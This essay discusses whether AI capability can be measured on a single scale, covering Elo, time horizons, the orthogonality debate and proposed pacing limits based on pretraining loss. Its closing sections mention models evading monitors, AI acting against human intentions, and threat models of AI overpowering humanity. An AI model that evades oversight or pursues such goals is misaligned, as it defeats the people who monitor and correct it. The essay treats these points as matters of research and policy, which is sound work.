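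The word "explosion" adds a claim about speed. Suppose four successive machines pass a test of design skill 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% of the time. The gains are 25 points, then 12.5, then 6.25, so progress seems to be slowing. But the machines fail once in every 2, 4, 8 and 16 attempts, so by that measure their reliability keeps doubling. To say which measure shows the true growth in design skill, we would need an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal gains in skill.

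Calendar time has proper units, but it doesn't measure how much each redesign improves an AI. If the first redesign takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will fit into 24 months, but even a thousand might add up to only a small improvement. Gregory Lewis makes a similar point about counting new models in his August 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. A company with a much better model could release it all at once or as 100 small upgrades. Counting each new top model as one step would make progress look slow in the first case and like a sudden burst in the second.

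### The missing interval scale

People often make claims about the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. Lewis argues that none of the usual measures can support such a claim about capability itself. One link connects the score to whatever the test measures, and a second connects that to what we care about. Scores can still put two models in the right order when these links are loose, but they give the size of the gap between the models only if both links are almost exact.

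Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players, come closest to having real units. The difference between two ratings R gives the chance of winning, if we ignore draws:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In chess, a lead of 100 Elo points always means a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or masters. This works because being good at chess mostly means winning games. It works less well for most other abilities. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob, and employers repeatedly choose between them. An employer who can detect a 1% difference will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only 50% differences will choose almost at random. If their choices were scored like chess games, Alice's rating would be far above Bob's with the first employer and about level with the second, although neither worker's productivity has changed.

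The equal spacing of the ECI comes from an assumed curve, as its makers showed when they tested a straight line. Lewis adds that the method assumes the curves for all benchmarks differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

This could affect the apparent acceleration in 2024. Developers were then introducing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and researchers were releasing many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. Progress may therefore look faster partly because the new tests favour what the new models do well. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the index may have correctly adjusted for the sharper tests. METR's time horizons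 also grew faster in 2024. Lewis suspects the same distortion there, because METR's tests combine a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones.

Time horizons have a true zero and a real unit, the minute, but they give odd results as a measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the 426-minute gain between these two versions would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the gain is about 1.3, compared with about 8.2 from one minute to 293. That seems more sensible, but the choice to count doublings doesn't come from the data.

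In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) argues more broadly that nobody has ever justified treating intelligence as something that comes in amounts. He quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who admitted in 1923 that intelligence as a measurable capacity had to be defined at the start as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. Testers could score the tests without being able to say what the scores measured.

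Brock's complaint works well against claims about amounts, but it is weaker against claims about order. Geologists rank minerals on the Mohs scale by which ones scratch which, so diamond, at 10, scratches corundum, at 9. The numbers don't show how much harder each mineral is, but the ranking is still good for choosing something to cut glass. We can also sometimes compare gaps without having units. Lewis points out that the United States is closer to Iceland in how democratic it is than to North Korea, although nobody has a unit of democracy. Someone can likewise say that one advance in AI was much larger than another when the difference is very plain, but "ninety per cent faster" is too exact for that kind of judgement.

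### Two senses of "intelligence"

An argument can also go wrong by changing what it means by intelligence halfway through. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, bring this charge against the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's survival. They give the argument two premises:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
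2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals, which is the orthogonality thesis.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means the same kind of general intelligence that humans have, but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide that the battle isn't worth winning. If the premises are about different things, the conclusion doesn't follow.

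Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. A machine with general intelligence should be able to reconsider its goals, as people do, so it might give up a plan to turn the world into paperclips. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never become dangerous. A chess program, for example, knows nothing beyond the board, and to threaten anyone it would have to work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon think it would be arbitrary to suppose that a machine could work this out but never consider whether winning is worth the harm. They imagine a Go program that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but can't think that winning by skill would be more honourable.

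The mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the program can think this but needn't act on it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would judge "better" by the number of paperclips, so it will usually keep its goal. He allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts the new goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine would then change its goal because that would result in more paperclips.

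In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung distinguishes the ability to reason about morality from the motive to act on it. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics without wanting to follow them. People sometimes change their deepest goals, but Dung replies that they don't reason themselves out of wanting food or oxygen, and that an AI's final goals may be as basic to it as those drives. Developers can already train nearly the same system to maximise almost any reward, including a meaningless video game score.

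These replies show that the ability to reflect on goals doesn't guarantee good ones, but not that a capable system will have a fixed final goal, which the paperclip example depends on. Häggström admits some circularity here. A stable desire for paperclips would be impossible if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all of these conditions hold, but doesn't rule it out. Dung thinks that even a necessary link between moral judgement and motivation would offer little protection, because it would imply only that a machine that calls killing wrong and kills anyway isn't making a sincere moral judgement.

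Neither side needs a single scale. Häggström says in a footnote that intelligence has many dimensions, and that raising it means increasing at least one without lowering any other (dominance). The orthogonality thesis could be restated as the claim that almost any ability profile can go with almost any final goal. The dispute would then be whether the abilities that make a system hard to control also tend to give it better goals. Both premises do need a system with goals, and Müller and Cannon themselves ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be a threat.

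### Three answers for those who speak of one measure

People who talk about AI passing the human level can give up the single scale and keep much of what they want to say. If a system scores aᵢ on task i, people score hᵢ, and the task has weight wᵢ, the difference between their totals is

Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − hᵢ).

If the system dominates people, meaning it scores at least as high on every test and higher on at least one, the weighted sum of the score differences is positive for any positive weights. The objection that all weights are arbitrary therefore doesn't affect the result. The tests don't need equal units either, because the system stays ahead under any rescaling of a test's marks that preserves their order.

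Dominance is little help in judging systems that fall short of it. We also can't use it to work out when AI will reach that point, how far above people a system is, or which of two such systems ranks higher. A single exception also removes the guarantee that a system ranks above people however the tasks are weighted. Suppose a system leads people by 5 points on nine tasks and trails by 5 on a tenth. It still ranks above them unless the tenth task gets at least half the total weight, which few people would give it. But that calculation only works if a point counts the same on every task, so the problem of units returns.

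Reeves (2025), in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, defends speaking loosely of "human-level" AI by comparing intelligence with size. He quotes a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. *Supersized Machines* asks whether "human-level largeness" means human height, volume or weight, and concludes that no machine could be larger than a person. This is absurd because a cargo ship is obviously larger than a person, even though size has many dimensions. Reeves would similarly say that AI has reached the human level once we can no longer find ways in which it is less capable than people.

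The comparison works best when the gap is enormous. A giraffe is taller than a hippopotamus but usually weighs less, so which is larger depends on why someone is asking. We would compare their heights if they had to pass under a bridge and their weights if they had to walk across it. Comparing current AI models with people is more like comparing the giraffe with the hippopotamus than the ship with the person. Size also has familiar units and few dimensions, while nobody has a complete list of mental abilities.

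Reeves concedes that chimpanzees may be smarter than people in a few specific ways, but says this stopped mattering once people could reshape the world. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped him with the argument, still expects any AI to do some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for it. He thinks a capable system would learn to avoid its weak points, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but would still run into some of them if it attempted something very large. These weak points would make AI fail in stranger ways but would not make it safe.

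Chimpanzees show that a species can lose control of its future without being worse at everything, but not which abilities determine which species has control. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects to a similar comparison by Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that the fate of gorillas depends on what people do. Brock wants to know what a machine could accomplish and how that would become power over people who resist it, and saying that it will be much smarter doesn't explain either.

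The third answer is to name the ability the argument needs. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity by being superior in a few strategically important areas, without being a superintelligence. For Good's intelligence explosion, the ability is AI research, which can partly be measured by how long the research takes. If a company using AI develops a model in six months that would otherwise have taken twelve, AI has doubled the speed of its research. This calculation requires an estimate of how long people would have taken alone, but it doesn't require a unit of intelligence, because the resulting model is the same in both cases.

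METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard such estimates are to make. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's help. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Comparing two periods also returns us to the problem of equating later gains with earlier ones.

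AI research requires several abilities, including writing code, choosing experiments and noticing which results matter. A system could be superhuman at writing code but poor at choosing experiments, and the slowest step would then limit the speed-up. Even a system that was excellent at every part of AI research might be bad at persuasion or military planning. An argument that faster research leads to power over people must therefore include some reason to think the research will produce those other abilities.

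### What a limit on AI development has to measure

These distinctions matter for plans to slow AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, November 2026) recommended that such plans measure a language model by its perplexity after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. Perplexity shows how well the model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, 0.69 in this case, and a lower loss means better prediction.

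Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit only has to separate the more dangerous models from the less dangerous ones, so it doesn't need an interval scale.

Loss can get even that order wrong, as Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The table compares the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's own capability index, using figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article.

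| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. This objection depends only on the order of the scores, not on whether AECI points are equally spaced.

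Kaplan has two further objections, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). A developer could change its training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also concerned that developers could spend the pause finding better ways to train models.

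A shared limit also needs figures that mean the same thing at every company. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. A model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.39. A model that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one half, has an average loss of 0.69 per token, although its prediction is no better. Measuring loss per word on the same text would remove this difference. oaoage notes that only the trends are comparable, because each company currently measures loss on its own code.

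A speed limit is harder to design than a fixed limit, because its designers have to decide how much progress is too much. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A cap of 0.03 a year would have allowed all the earlier progress and forbidden the recent pace. But the step from GPT-4o to o3, one of the largest gains in the table, would hardly have counted toward the cap. It raised the AECI score by 22 points while lowering the loss by only about 0.002, roughly a month's progress at the earlier rate.

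Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed rules that include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Because the wait is measured in days, regulators don't have to decide how many points of capability a year are safe, though someone must still decide which models count as "much stronger".

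Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A single total could hide a dangerous change in any of these. A model might become much better at evading monitors and slightly worse at chemistry without changing its overall score. With separate limits, nobody has to decide how much each measure counts, because a developer has to stop when a model crosses any one limit, however low its other scores are.

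Separate limits have drawbacks too. If each of four measures had an independent 10% chance of wrongly showing that a safe model had crossed its limit, developers would stop unnecessarily for about 34% of safe models. Regulators could raise the limits to reduce these false alarms, but they would then miss more of the dangerous models.

The four measures also leave out disposition. Testing whether a model can evade monitoring when asked doesn't show whether it tends to do so on its own. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well people oversee what AI agents do on the company's own systems. Records of what those agents did without instructions would be better evidence of their tendencies than any capability score, if the monitors caught that behavior.
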